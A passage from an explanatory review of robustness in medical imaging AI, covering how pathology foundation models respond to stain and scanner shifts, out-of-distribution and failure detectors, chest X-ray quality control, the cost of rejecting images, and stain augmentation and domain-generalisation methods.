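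DINOv2-B was pretrained without pathology slides, yet its Robustness Index is higher than those of 12 of the 20 pathology models. It was also the least accurate of all 21 models at separating tumour from normal tissue, at 91.9%, and its features were the least predictive of the hospital a slide came from. Pathology pretraining therefore seems to strengthen both the tissue signal and the hospital signal, and in many models it strengthens the hospital signal more. Hibou-L, which was pretrained on more than a million slides, has the worst margin between the two.

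CRoMa can detect only the influences that researchers label in advance. In these tests the label was the hospital, which groups together the effects of scanner, stain, tissue preparation and possibly differences between patients.

### Changing the stain or the scanner

The PLISM dataset allows the effects of stain and scanner to be studied separately. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers stained sections of 46 human tissue types under 13 H and E protocols and scanned them on seven slide scanners, producing 91 versions of the same set of tissues. After alignment, each tile has a counterpart at the same position in every version.

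*DistillPath* (Kaspar, 2026) defines the benchmark's overall score as the mean of four numbers. One is the cosine similarity between the features of matching tiles. The other three measure how often a tile's true counterpart is among the ten most similar tiles in another version, when the scanner, the stain or both have changed. Li and colleagues report these results.

| Model | Average | Found after scanner change | Found after stain change | Found after both | Similarity |
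|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.607 | 0.793 | 0.424 | 0.280 | 0.933 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.480 | 0.744 | 0.327 | 0.166 | 0.685 |
| Virchow2 | 0.464 | 0.609 | 0.306 | 0.163 | 0.777 |
| UNI2-h | 0.332 | 0.501 | 0.190 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.164 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0.557 |

High similarity means little by itself, because a network that returned the same features for every tile would have a similarity of 1 but could not pick out any counterpart. HERO leads H-optimus-0 by 0.127 on average, and about half of that lead comes from similarity. Its lead in finding counterparts is smaller but still clear.

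Every model in the table was less robust to a new stain than to a new scanner. Part of this difference comes from the design of the dataset. A laboratory can scan one section seven times, but it needs a fresh section for each stain, and neighbouring sections do not contain exactly the same cells. Some of the stains are also extreme. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) excludes two of the 13 because soaking tissue in haematoxylin overnight makes it unrealistically dark. Models may therefore handle stain changes better on routine slides than these results suggest.

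Smaller networks can also be consistent. Kaspar lists a score of 0.540 for H0-mini, which has 86 million parameters and was trained to imitate H-optimus-0, a network with 1.1 billion. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't include H0-mini, which would rank second if both teams used the same tiles.

### What HERO's developers changed

HERO's developers at Caris started with 1.126 billion tiles from about 575,000 slides, digitised on three kinds of scanner. A few common tissue types dominate such an archive. The female genital tract, for example, accounted for 7% of the slides but 27% of the tiles, because the sections are large.

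To balance the collection, the team used an existing network to sort the tiles into 10,000 groups of similar appearance and limited the number taken from each. If the limit were 100,000, a group of five million tiles would contribute 100,000 and a group of 20,000 would contribute all 20,000 of its tiles, so the ratio between them would fall from 250:1 to 5:1. The final training set had 500 million tiles.

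During training, the team randomly varied the strength of the haematoxylin and eosin in each crop to imitate staining differences between laboratories. Long training tends to degrade the relationships between small patches within a tile, so a final stage, called Gram anchoring, kept these relationships close to those in an earlier version of the network.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of only one of these changes, Gram anchoring, which raised the average Robustness Index from 0.881 to 0.892. Even without it, HERO scored higher than Virchow2. The researchers suggest that the varied archive and the balancing account for much of HERO's robustness, but they did not train a version without either, so the main cause is unknown.

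They also report that HERO had the highest index on all three PathoROB datasets, but they compared it with only six other models. Filiot and colleagues found that GenBio-PathFM scored higher than HERO on Camelyon and Tolkach-ESCA, and Grisi and colleagues also found that it scored higher on Camelyon. Mascaret scores higher than HERO on all three datasets.

HERO was robust to differences in scanners and stains but not to adversarial inputs. In a white-box attack, its F1 score fell by 44.5%, the second-largest drop among eight models. Virchow2 had the smallest drop, 31.1%, but the universal pattern described earlier cut its accuracy to about a quarter.

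### Do robust features lead to robust diagnoses?

Whether a classifier relies on the hospital signal in frozen features depends on its training data, as in Zech's pneumonia experiment. Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on equally sized sets in which the link between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to complete. They measured the loss of accuracy on balanced test sets as a share of each classifier's original advantage over chance. On a two-class task, where chance is 0.50, a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 is a 35% loss, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 is a 100% loss.

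Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation between margin and retained accuracy was 0.88 to 0.93 on new images from the training hospitals, and 0.64 to 0.85 on images from other hospitals. This is good evidence that robust features protect against shortcuts, at least when a shortcut is available. The weaker correlation at other hospitals suggests that accuracy there also depends on factors the margin does not measure.

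If the training data offer no shortcut, more robust features may make little difference to accuracy. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* describes further training that raised the Robustness Index of seven models by 0.048 to 0.366. But the accuracy of predicting a tile's class from its nearest neighbours changed by no more than 0.005 on average across the PathoROB datasets. Those datasets are balanced across hospitals, so information about the hospital doesn't help predict the class, and weakening it does little harm to accuracy.

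Models with a moderate index can still perform well. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes in stain and scanner. It describes the robustness of UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN as encouraging, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

Even a model with stable features needs a suitable decision threshold. The contrastive fine-tuning paper cites an experiment in which researchers digitised the same slides with different scanners. The models' AUC stayed largely stable, but their calibration changed with the scanner, which could move a patient's score across a treatment threshold.

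### Had the models already seen the test images?

Pretraining without labels can adapt a network's features to the stains and scanners in the test images, although it cannot teach the network the correct answers. Nine of the 20 pathology models in Grisi and colleagues' study had TCGA images in their pretraining data, and one of PathoROB's datasets comes from TCGA.

Midnight-12k, which was pretrained only on TCGA, had the highest median margin on the TCGA test but came seventh on Camelyon. Grisi and colleagues found signs that the overlap between its training and test data helped it on TCGA. But overlap does not guarantee a good score. Phikon was also trained on TCGA and did badly on the TCGA test, and GPFM, the only model known to have been trained on Camelyon, had a negative median margin on Camelyon.

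Overlap between pretraining and test data could also explain an odd result. Grisi and colleagues tested four models that summarise an entire slide, using 1,000 prostate biopsies from the public PANDA collection. MOOZY separated benign from cancerous biopsies best and lost the least accuracy when its classifier could use the hospital as a shortcut, although its median margin was slightly negative. MOOZY's developers had included PANDA in its pretraining data.

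Outsiders cannot fully check the overlap for Mascaret. Filiot and colleagues state that none of the five Camelyon hospitals contributed to its further training, but according to the contrastive fine-tuning paper, they had not published the training data or the method as of September 2026.

GlaS has the same problem. *Segment Anything in Pathology Images with Natural Language* notes that MedSAM and BiomedParse, two general medical segmentation models, had GlaS in their training data. The paper's own model, PathSegmentor, was also trained on it. A high GlaS score is therefore not evidence that any of the three can handle unfamiliar slides.

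The same paper offers a better test on five datasets excluded from PathSegmentor's training. On these datasets, foundation models generally outlined nuclei and cells better than networks trained on single datasets, which supports the case for broad training. The scores were still modest. PathSegmentor's Dice score ranged from 0.319 to 0.705 on the four datasets where the task was to outline all nuclei.

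### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in text. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three medical ones (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma-1.5) and two general-purpose ones (GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash), along with two segmentation models, on images with simulated faults. Of the 40 kinds of fault, 28 imitate problems specific to one type of imaging, such as metal streaks in CT or bubbles in endoscopy. The team set five levels of severity based on how much each fault changed the structure of the image.

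The largest losses were in visual grounding, where a model must draw a box around a structure named in the question. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and MedGemma-1.5's from 69.2% to 29.0%. The team had trained the medical models for this task with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters. The general-purpose models did not get this training and scored between 0% and 10% even on clean images, so the comparison does not show which kind of model is more robust.

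In question answering, no model received extra training. Gemini-2.5-flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points on faulty ones. GPT-4o-mini fell only about six points from 50.0%, which put it about 13 points ahead of Gemini on the faulty images. MedGemma lost 3.1 points.

Medical pretraining may have helped MedGemma, but GPT-4o-mini was nearly as stable and is not a medical model. The general-purpose models were more accurate on clean images, so the medical models had less accuracy to lose. Cui and colleagues do not say how often Gemini declined to answer or replied in an unusable format, which could explain part of its drop in accuracy. The models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size.

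Caption scores fell by less than 7%, but the measure used, BLEU, is a poor guide to safety. It counts word sequences that match a reference caption, and losing a single word can reverse the diagnosis, as when "no fracture" becomes "fracture".

The segmentation models lost much less performance than the grounding models. Their average overlap score (Jaccard index) fell by 0.025 when the team retrained the whole network and by 0.048 when it used LoRA. Cui and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most for robustness, but its effect depended on the model. For general faults such as noise and blur, SAM-Med2D's average drop was 0.019 with full retraining and 0.051 with LoRA, while MedSAM's was 0.021 and 0.025.

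GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash are small, fast models from 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The results show the risk of choosing a general-purpose model by its accuracy on clean images, but they do not measure the error rates of current models.

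## Can a system recognise an input it should not judge?

Because no model handles every image well, developers also build systems that refuse some images and send them to a person. Current methods catch many obviously misplaced images but often miss confident errors on images that look ordinary. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that misplaced images, such as photographs of the outside of the eye and even chest X-rays, can enter a workflow meant for retinal photographs.

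### Why a classifier can be confident about the wrong kind of image

A skin-lesion classifier with two classes, benign and melanoma, has no answer that means "this is not skin". Its last step, the softmax function, converts a raw score z_k for each class into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier's probabilities for benign and melanoma always add up to 1, so it must label even a photograph of a chair as one or the other. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two raw scores. Scores of 12 and 10 give the first class a probability of 88%, and so do scores of −10 and −12. An image with almost no sign of either class can therefore get the same confidence as a typical melanoma.

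Confidence can even rise as images become stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into regions and applies a simple formula, f(x) = Vx + a, within each one. If someone multiplies an input by an ever larger number t, it eventually stays in a single region, where the scores are

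$$f(tx) = t\,Vx + a$$

The gap between two classes' scores then grows in proportion to t, unless both scores grow at the same rate. If the gap is 2t, the leading class has a probability of 88% when t is 1 and 99.8% when t is 3.

Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image cannot be infinitely far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that distance from the training data therefore cannot make confidence on images arbitrarily high. The theorem shows that high confidence is not evidence of a familiar input, but it does not establish how often the problem occurs in hospitals.

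*AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics* (Dippel, Prenißl and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Dolezal and colleagues, who built a model to distinguish two types of lung cancer and estimate its own uncertainty. When they gave it slides of other cancers, it confidently assigned 21.5% of them to one of the two lung cancers.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detector rejects an image if the classifier's highest class probability, max p_k, is below a threshold. It needs no extra training and works best on borderline cases, where two classes have similar scores. It misses any image for which the classifier gives a wrong class a high probability, such as the images of other cancers in Dolezal's experiment.

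An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train from different random starting points. If the networks disagree about an image, at least one of them must be wrong. For segmentation, a detector can compare the M outlines S_1 to S_M in pairs and average their Dice scores:

$$\kappa = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{Dice}(S_i, S_j)$$

With three networks, pairwise scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 average to a confidence of 0.7. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computation, runs one network several times with randomly chosen parts switched off each time. Both versions miss errors that all the outlines share, which are likely when the networks have learned from the same images.

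The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features z lie from the average training features μ. It divides by the usual spread of the features, which the covariance matrix Σ describes:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Suppose two unrelated features, brightness and sharpness, have standard deviations of 10 and 1 in the training data. An image 10 units brighter than average has a distance of 1, but one 10 units sharper than average has a distance of 10. This detector is good at detecting images from a new scanner. It can miss a small lesion that barely changes the features, and it cannot detect a difference that the features do not record.

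Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image with an encoder h and rebuilds it with a decoder g. Developers train it only on normal images, so it should rebuild abnormal ones badly:

$$e(x) = \|x - g(h(x))\|^2$$

Small abnormalities are easy to miss when unusual images are detected by an autoencoder's total squared reconstruction error. In an image of 256 × 256 pixels, an ordinary error of 0.02 per pixel gives a total of about 26. A lesion of 100 pixels with an error of 0.3 per pixel adds only 9, which could be less than the normal variation between healthy patients. An autoencoder may also reconstruct a blurred image very well, because there is little detail to get wrong.

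### An unfamiliar image does not always lead to a wrong answer

Every scan from a new hospital is unfamiliar in some sense, but a model may still read most of them correctly. Suppose a model makes 25 errors on 500 familiar scans and 50 errors on 500 scans from a new hospital. A detector that perfectly separates the two groups would reject all 500 new scans, including 450 that the model read correctly, and would miss the 25 errors on familiar scans, a third of the total.

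In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) found that the Mahalanobis detector was the best at recognising scans from a different source on most of their datasets, but was not among the best at identifying bad outlines.

Recognising unfamiliar scans can still be useful. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) argue that where training data are too scarce to make a model robust, a hospital may gain more from a detector that flags even subtle changes. They tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets, grouped by how much the images differed from the training data. In the pathology benchmark, images from a new scanner counted as a mild change, a tumour from another species as "near" out-of-distribution, and cervical cells with a different stain as "far". Detectors that had done well on everyday photographs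 were often not the best for medical images.

Many tests use only the easiest cases. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a detector tested on 50 MRI images and 50 foreign images, including photographs and X-rays. Its false-positive rate of 2% means it wrongly rejected one MRI image, so it must have caught all 50 foreign images. However, that result is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The paper acknowledges that brain CT scans and damaged MRI images would be harder and that it did not test them.

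### How well do detectors predict errors?

To compare detectors, Zenk and colleagues ranked images by confidence and calculated the average error of the images a system would accept at each confidence threshold. For segmentation, the error of an image is one minus its Dice score. The average of these values over all thresholds is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and lower values are better.

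In their example, four images have errors of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72. If a detector ranks them perfectly, the average error is 0.1 when the system accepts only the best image, 0.30 for the best two, 0.43 for the best three and 0.51 for all four. The AURC is the mean of these four averages, about 0.33. Swapping the two worst images in the ranking barely changes the AURC. Swapping the two best raises it to 0.43, because the system is then most confident in a poor outline. An ordinary rank correlation would penalise both swaps equally.

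Zenk's team applied this measure to six collections of MRI and CT scans, five of which included a deliberate shift such as a new scanner or hospital. Using pairwise Dice, ensembles of five networks were consistently the best, and Monte Carlo dropout was a close second. On kidney tumours and COVID-19 lung lesions, the ensemble's AURC was more than 0.1 below that of a common baseline, which averages one network's uncertainty over all pixels. Part of this gain came from the ensemble's better outlines, not from better failure detection.

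A known weakness of the baseline is that it can give a large organ a worse score than a small one merely because the large organ has more edge, and edges are always somewhat uncertain. Another method, a separate network trained to predict the Dice score, often came third but did badly on the COVID-19 scans and on the prostate collection, which had only 26 training cases.

Some prostate scans in the test set came from patients with a coil in the rectum, which none of the training scans had. The outlines were often badly wrong, but the networks disagreed so much that the ensemble usually gave a warning. In one kidney scan, however, the networks all marked masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney. Because they agreed, the system gave no warning of the error.

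Results for classification are less encouraging. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) compared nine confidence scores on skin photographs, chest X-rays, lung nodules and cell microscopy. The table gives AURC as a percentage for four of the scores. ConfidNet and the method of DeVries and Taylor train a network to estimate its own confidence.

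| Test images | Highest probability | Highest probability with dropout | ConfidNet | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, familiar sources | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-rays, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Lung nodules, familiar types | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Lung nodules, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 20.2 |
| Skin lesions, familiar types | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
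| Skin lesions, new types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 45.5 |

No specialised method reliably beat using the classifier's highest class probability as the confidence score, although dropout improved that score slightly on most tests. DeVries and Taylor's method was the best of the four on familiar lung nodules and the worst on unfamiliar ones, so developers who tested only on familiar images would have chosen the wrong detector. On skin lesions of a new type, about half of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over all thresholds. This average, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so these figures do not show how much of the failure was due to the detector.

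Some malignant lesions from a new clinic were small, bright and round, like the benign lesions in the training data. The classifier placed them deep among the benign cases, where its confidence is high. Bungert and colleagues conclude that none of the confidence scores they tested prevents silent failures reliably enough for clinical use.

Softmax confidence, the simple method, also performed well in other benchmarks. Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, found that no advanced score consistently beat it across their medical datasets. Outside medicine, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found it the best overall.

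### Marking uncertain glands

An early example for glands is MILD-Net, a segmentation network that Graham, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MILD-Net*, tested on GlaS. The software makes n altered copies of an image by flipping, rotating or blurring it or by adding noise. It then calculates the mean prediction for each pixel and how much the predictions vary:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\Phi_i(x)) \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(\Phi_i(x)) - \mu\big)^2$$

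Here Φ_i is one of the random alterations. The values of σ form a map of uncertain areas. To score a whole gland, the software removes the boundary, which is always uncertain, and averages σ over the remaining pixels.

Using the mean prediction raised F1 on Part B of GlaS from 0.809 to 0.844. When Graham and colleagues also discarded the most uncertain glands and kept about 75%, F1 rose to 0.913 on Part B, and from 0.914 to 0.930 on Part A. But they also removed the matching reference glands, so the discarded glands did not count as misses.

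This choice can change the score substantially. Suppose a model outlines 80 of 100 glands correctly and the other 20 badly, which gives an F1 of 0.80. It then discards 20 uncertain outlines, 15 of them bad. F1 rises to 0.83 if all 100 reference glands still count, and to 0.94 if the 20 that match the discarded outlines are removed too. The higher figure is reasonable for a researcher who wants to measure only clearly outlined glands, but the lower one is more useful to a pathologist who needs every gland.

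The method also gives no score to a gland the model missed completely. If the uncertain glands are mostly malignant, leaving them out could make a tumour look less aggressive.

### Quality control for chest X-rays

A quality-control system checks images before they reach a diagnostic model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, which helps developers clean large collections of X-rays before training. AutoQC standardises brightness, corrects rotation, crops empty borders, removes text and marks unsuitable images for review or exclusion.

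The study used 21,862 X-rays, one per patient, from 39 centres in seven countries. That total includes the British and Spanish data used for development. Three other datasets served as the external test.

AutoQC removed all text and annotations, which a model could use as shortcuts, from 88.5% of the test images. Another 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5% of images, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for an annotation and painted over part of the lungs. Developers would need to check for such changes, because they could hide disease.

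AutoQC correctly passed 96.7% of the good images but caught only 34.0% of the poor ones. Most of the poor images it missed had scratches or missing pixels, which were especially common in one of the test datasets. When Selby's team left out images with these faults, AutoQC caught 100% of the remaining poor images, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 97%. The system recognised faults such as blur and low contrast very well, but a hospital where scratches or missing pixels are common could get a result much closer to 34%.

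Checking the information stored with each file would not solve the problem. The description field included the X-ray view in only 56.5% of files, and in 2.9% of those it would have led software to label a side view as a frontal one.

Some diagnostic products can decline to classify an image. *Role of an Automated Deep Learning Algorithm for Reliable Screening of Abnormality* (2022) tested one of them, qXR, at 35 centres in India. qXR sorts chest X-rays into normal, abnormal and "to be reviewed". The study excluded X-rays of other body parts and those with an incomplete view of the lungs or excessive motion artefacts, so its results do not show whether qXR would mark such images "to be reviewed".

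### Finding rare diseases without training on them

Sometimes the image is good but the disease is unfamiliar. In the stomach and colon biopsies that Dippel and colleagues collected at the Charité hospital in Berlin, the ten most common findings made up about 90% of cases. The remaining 10% included 56 diseases, many of them cancers, and some appeared on only one slide, which is not enough for an ordinary classifier to learn them.

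The team therefore trained a network to recognise common findings. The team's best method, outlier exposure, uses two sets of image patches, one showing common findings in the stomach and the other showing tissue from elsewhere, such as the prostate, kidney and liver. The network learns to tell the two sets apart, and the anomaly score is the probability it gives that a new patch belongs to the second set. The team built a separate detector for the colon in the same way.

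The software scores a slide by averaging the highest 10% of its patch scores. Suppose a slide has 1,000 patches, of which 50 show a tumour and score 0.9 while the rest score 0.1. The average over the whole slide is only 0.14, but the average of the top 100 patches is 0.5, so a small tumour still stands out.

The AUC for separating rare from common findings was 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon. It was highest for cancers, including lymphomas, sarcomas and melanomas that had spread from the skin, although the network had trained on none of them. On slides from a Munich hospital that used a different scanner, the AUC was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon. That test was somewhat easier than routine work, because the team left out slides with pronounced tears and matched the severity of colon inflammation to the Berlin cases.

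The detector missed some subtle changes in the colon. One was spirochaetosis, an infection in which bacteria form a thin, fuzzy line on the tissue surface. Another was pseudomelanosis coli, a harmless brown discolouration. Two kinds of colitis that pathologists confirm with special stains were also difficult to detect. None of these looks much like tissue from another organ, which may be why training on other organs did not help.

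Dippel and colleagues also calculated how many common cases the detector could clear without a pathologist at different levels of sensitivity to rare findings.

| Rare findings caught | Stomach cases cleared | Colon cases cleared | Colon cases cleared, ignoring spirochaetosis and pseudomelanosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.2% | 4.2% | 22.3% |
| 99% | 51.9% | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| 95% | 72.9% | 38.2% | 85.2% |

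They conclude that up to a third of biopsies with common findings could be diagnosed automatically "without the risk of missing" rarer diseases. In *AI in medicine*, a press release from LMU Munich, the pathologist Frederick Klauschen puts the share at a quarter to a third of cases.

The claim of no risk is too strong. The team chose each threshold using the same slides on which it measured sensitivity, and had only 100 slides with rare findings for each organ. Even with a threshold fixed beforehand, a detector that caught all 100 could still miss up to 3% of such cases. For the colon, the full detector cleared only 4.2% of cases at that threshold, and the higher figure leaves out two conditions that it has difficulty detecting.

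Artefacts also raised the anomaly score, though less than disease did. The AUC for detecting patches with artefacts was 0.76 in the stomach and 0.81 in the colon, compared with about 0.91 and 0.90 for patches with rare findings. In routine use, the system would therefore flag some patches because of a fold or a pen mark.

### The cost of refusing an image

Most flags are false when anomalies are rare, just as they are when attacks are rare. Suppose a hospital uses a detector that catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of other scans. If 100 of 10,000 scans are anomalous, the detector raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, so 84% of its flags are false. The table shows how the result changes with the detector and the hospital.

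| Anomalous scans in 10,000 | Normal scans wrongly flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 950 | 450 | 32% |

The last row has about the same share of unusual cases as the Charité biopsies, and most of its flags are correct. A false flag also does little harm in a pathology department, where a pathologist would have examined the slide anyway, but it does much more in a clinic with no specialist.

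In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described what happened when clinics in Thailand began using the company's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images because they were not clear enough to grade. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, so patients' pupils stayed small and the photographs came out dim or blurred.

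Rejecting a poor photograph protects the model's accuracy but leaves the patient without a result. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist, often at another hospital, which could mean travelling and losing a day's work. Nurses were frustrated because they thought they could read some of the rejected images themselves.

The share of patients affected can be larger than the share of images refused. If a clinic takes one photograph of each eye and refers anyone with a refused photograph, and the system refuses 20% of photographs independently, then 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of patients need a referral. The true share would be lower if a patient's two photographs tend to fail together. The clinic could retake photographs, but patients would then wait longer. Google could lower the quality threshold, but the system would then grade more of the images on which it is most likely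 to be wrong.

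## Which training and adaptation methods reduce the loss?

A system could refuse fewer images if its model were more accurate. Training the model on copies of its images with randomly altered stain colours has produced one of the largest gains at unseen hospitals. If the new hospital supplies unlabelled images, software can also realign the model's features or scores, although this can do harm when the mix of patients differs. A few labelled images can correct overconfident probabilities, but making the answers more accurate usually takes more.

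### Separating the dyes

Stain normalisation recolours every slide to resemble a reference slide. It uses colour deconvolution to estimate how much of each of the two dyes a pixel contains. This works because the dyes' absorbances add up.

Suppose one unit of haematoxylin has an absorbance of 0.30 for red, 0.40 for green and 0.15 for blue, and one unit of eosin has 0.05, 0.40 and 0.10. The software processes a pixel with red, green and blue values of 121, 64 and 161 in four steps.

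1. It converts each value v to an absorbance, log₁₀(255/v), which gives 0.32, 0.60 and 0.20.
2. It looks for the amounts of haematoxylin, h, and eosin, e, that best fit these absorbances:

$$0.30h + 0.05e = 0.32 \qquad 0.40h + 0.40e = 0.60 \qquad 0.15h + 0.10e = 0.20$$

3. The solution is about h = 1.0 and e = 0.5. If haematoxylin is typically 25% stronger on this slide than on the reference slide, the software divides h by 1.25, which gives 0.8.
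4. It calculates the absorbances for the new amounts and converts them back into pixel values of 139, 77 and 172.

The method addresses only the part of acquisition shift that comes from colour. It cannot sharpen a blurred scan or make one hospital's patients resemble another's. It can also remove real information. A slide full of tumour has more nuclei and therefore more haematoxylin, and software that treats this as strong staining will make the tumour paler, even on slides from the hospital that supplied the training data.

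*Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) claims that HistAuGAN, a network that recolours training images to match other hospitals' stains, can outperform stain normalisation. The evidence is indirect because the paper treats a model's score at the hospital that supplied its training images as the upper limit of what normalisation could achieve elsewhere. Another hospital's images may be easier, as Rhode Island's X-rays were for the network trained on National Institutes of Health images.

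Intensity normalisation plays a similar role in radiology. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) tested it on a model that classifies breast density. Restricting each image to the brightness range set for display gave a limited improvement on one manufacturer's mammograms. The paper suggests that the improvement was limited because radiologists often adjust that range by hand and because detectors from different manufacturers may respond differently to the same X-rays.

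### Varying the colours during training

Stain augmentation separates the dyes in the same way, but then changes h and e at random each time an image is used in training, rather than moving them towards a reference. The label stays the same, so the model learns to rely less on the exact shade.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, explain why it matters which features augmentation varies. Images from different hospitals differ in features that are useless elsewhere, such as stain colour, and in features that remain useful, such as the appearance of advanced tumours, which are more common at some hospitals. Flipping images changes neither kind of feature, and forcing the model to ignore every difference between hospitals discards both. Stain augmentation varies the colour but preserves the shape of the tissue.

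Ordinary training with stain augmentation reached 90.5% accuracy on Camelyon17-WILDS, a benchmark for detecting breast cancer in lymph node images from a hospital not included in the training data. The best earlier result in the comparison was 75.3%.

Stain augmentation should reduce accuracy at the original hospital only slightly if the colour changes are moderate. Very large changes could hide a real sign of disease, such as unusually dark nuclei.

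### More hospitals or more images?

Gao and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that the number of training hospitals can limit performance however many images each one supplies. Suppose hospitals differ in 100 unrelated yes-or-no traits of colour and sharpness, and one of three training hospitals has sicker patients than the other two. A trait that each hospital has with a probability of 50% will match that pattern, or its exact opposite, with probability

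$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = 25\%$$

About 25 of the 100 traits would therefore identify the hospital with sicker patients perfectly, and a million more images from the same three hospitals would not reveal the coincidence. With ten hospitals, the probability that a given trait would do this is 0.2%, so probably none of the 100 would.

Training on images from several hospitals can address differences in patients as well as scanners, but hospitals often cannot share images. In federated learning, each hospital instead trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server averages the copies. In *FedMedICL*, Alhamoud, Ghunaim and colleagues (2024) simulated this by dividing each of six datasets among 10 or 50 imaginary hospitals whose patients differed in age or skin type.

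Showing the model each diagnosis equally often gave the best results on five of the six datasets, ahead of more elaborate methods such as SWAD, which averages a model's parameters over many training steps. The score was the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis, which favoured this simple method. On one dataset, no method did much better than chance. The simulated hospitals did not represent different scanners or stains, so the experiment provides little evidence about acquisition shift.

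### Objectives that penalise differences between hospitals

Domain-generalisation methods change what the model tries to minimise. A typical objective adds a penalty to the average error:

$$\text{average error} + \lambda \times \text{difference between the hospitals' features}$$

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between hospitals in the means and covariances of their features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) favours features that let the same classifier work best at every training hospital. Group DRO concentrates on whichever training hospital has the highest error, without using such a penalty.

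These methods are meant to correct for any difference between hospitals that appears in the training data. But if advanced tumours are more common at one hospital, a penalty on feature differences between hospitals may push the model to ignore signs of advanced disease, which would also lower its accuracy at the original hospitals.

Camelyon17-WILDS has been the main test of such methods in pathology. It contains 455,954 small patches from 50 slides, and the model must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. The training data come from three hospitals, the validation data from a fourth and the final test data from a fifth. *WILDS*, the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that models still did worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data, even when trained with methods designed for distribution shift.

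*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the benchmark's standard training and chose the final model using only data from familiar hospitals. The model's accuracy was 96.6% on held-out images from those hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth hospital and 67.3% at the fifth.

The following results at the test hospital come from two lists by Wizwand, a website that collects published scores. The first three are from *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)* and the rest are from *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*.

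| Method | Accuracy (%) | Listed date |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 70.3 | October 2022 |
| Group DRO | 68.4 | October 2022 |
| IRM | 64.2 | October 2022 |
| Ordinary training with targeted augmentation | 92.1 | July 2024 |
| ContriMix | 94.6 | July 2024 |
| Self-supervised vision transformer | 95.4 | July 2024 |

The two specialised objectives in the table did worse than ordinary training, and targeted augmentation came within about three points of the highest listed score. The results come from different papers, so small differences between them mean little.

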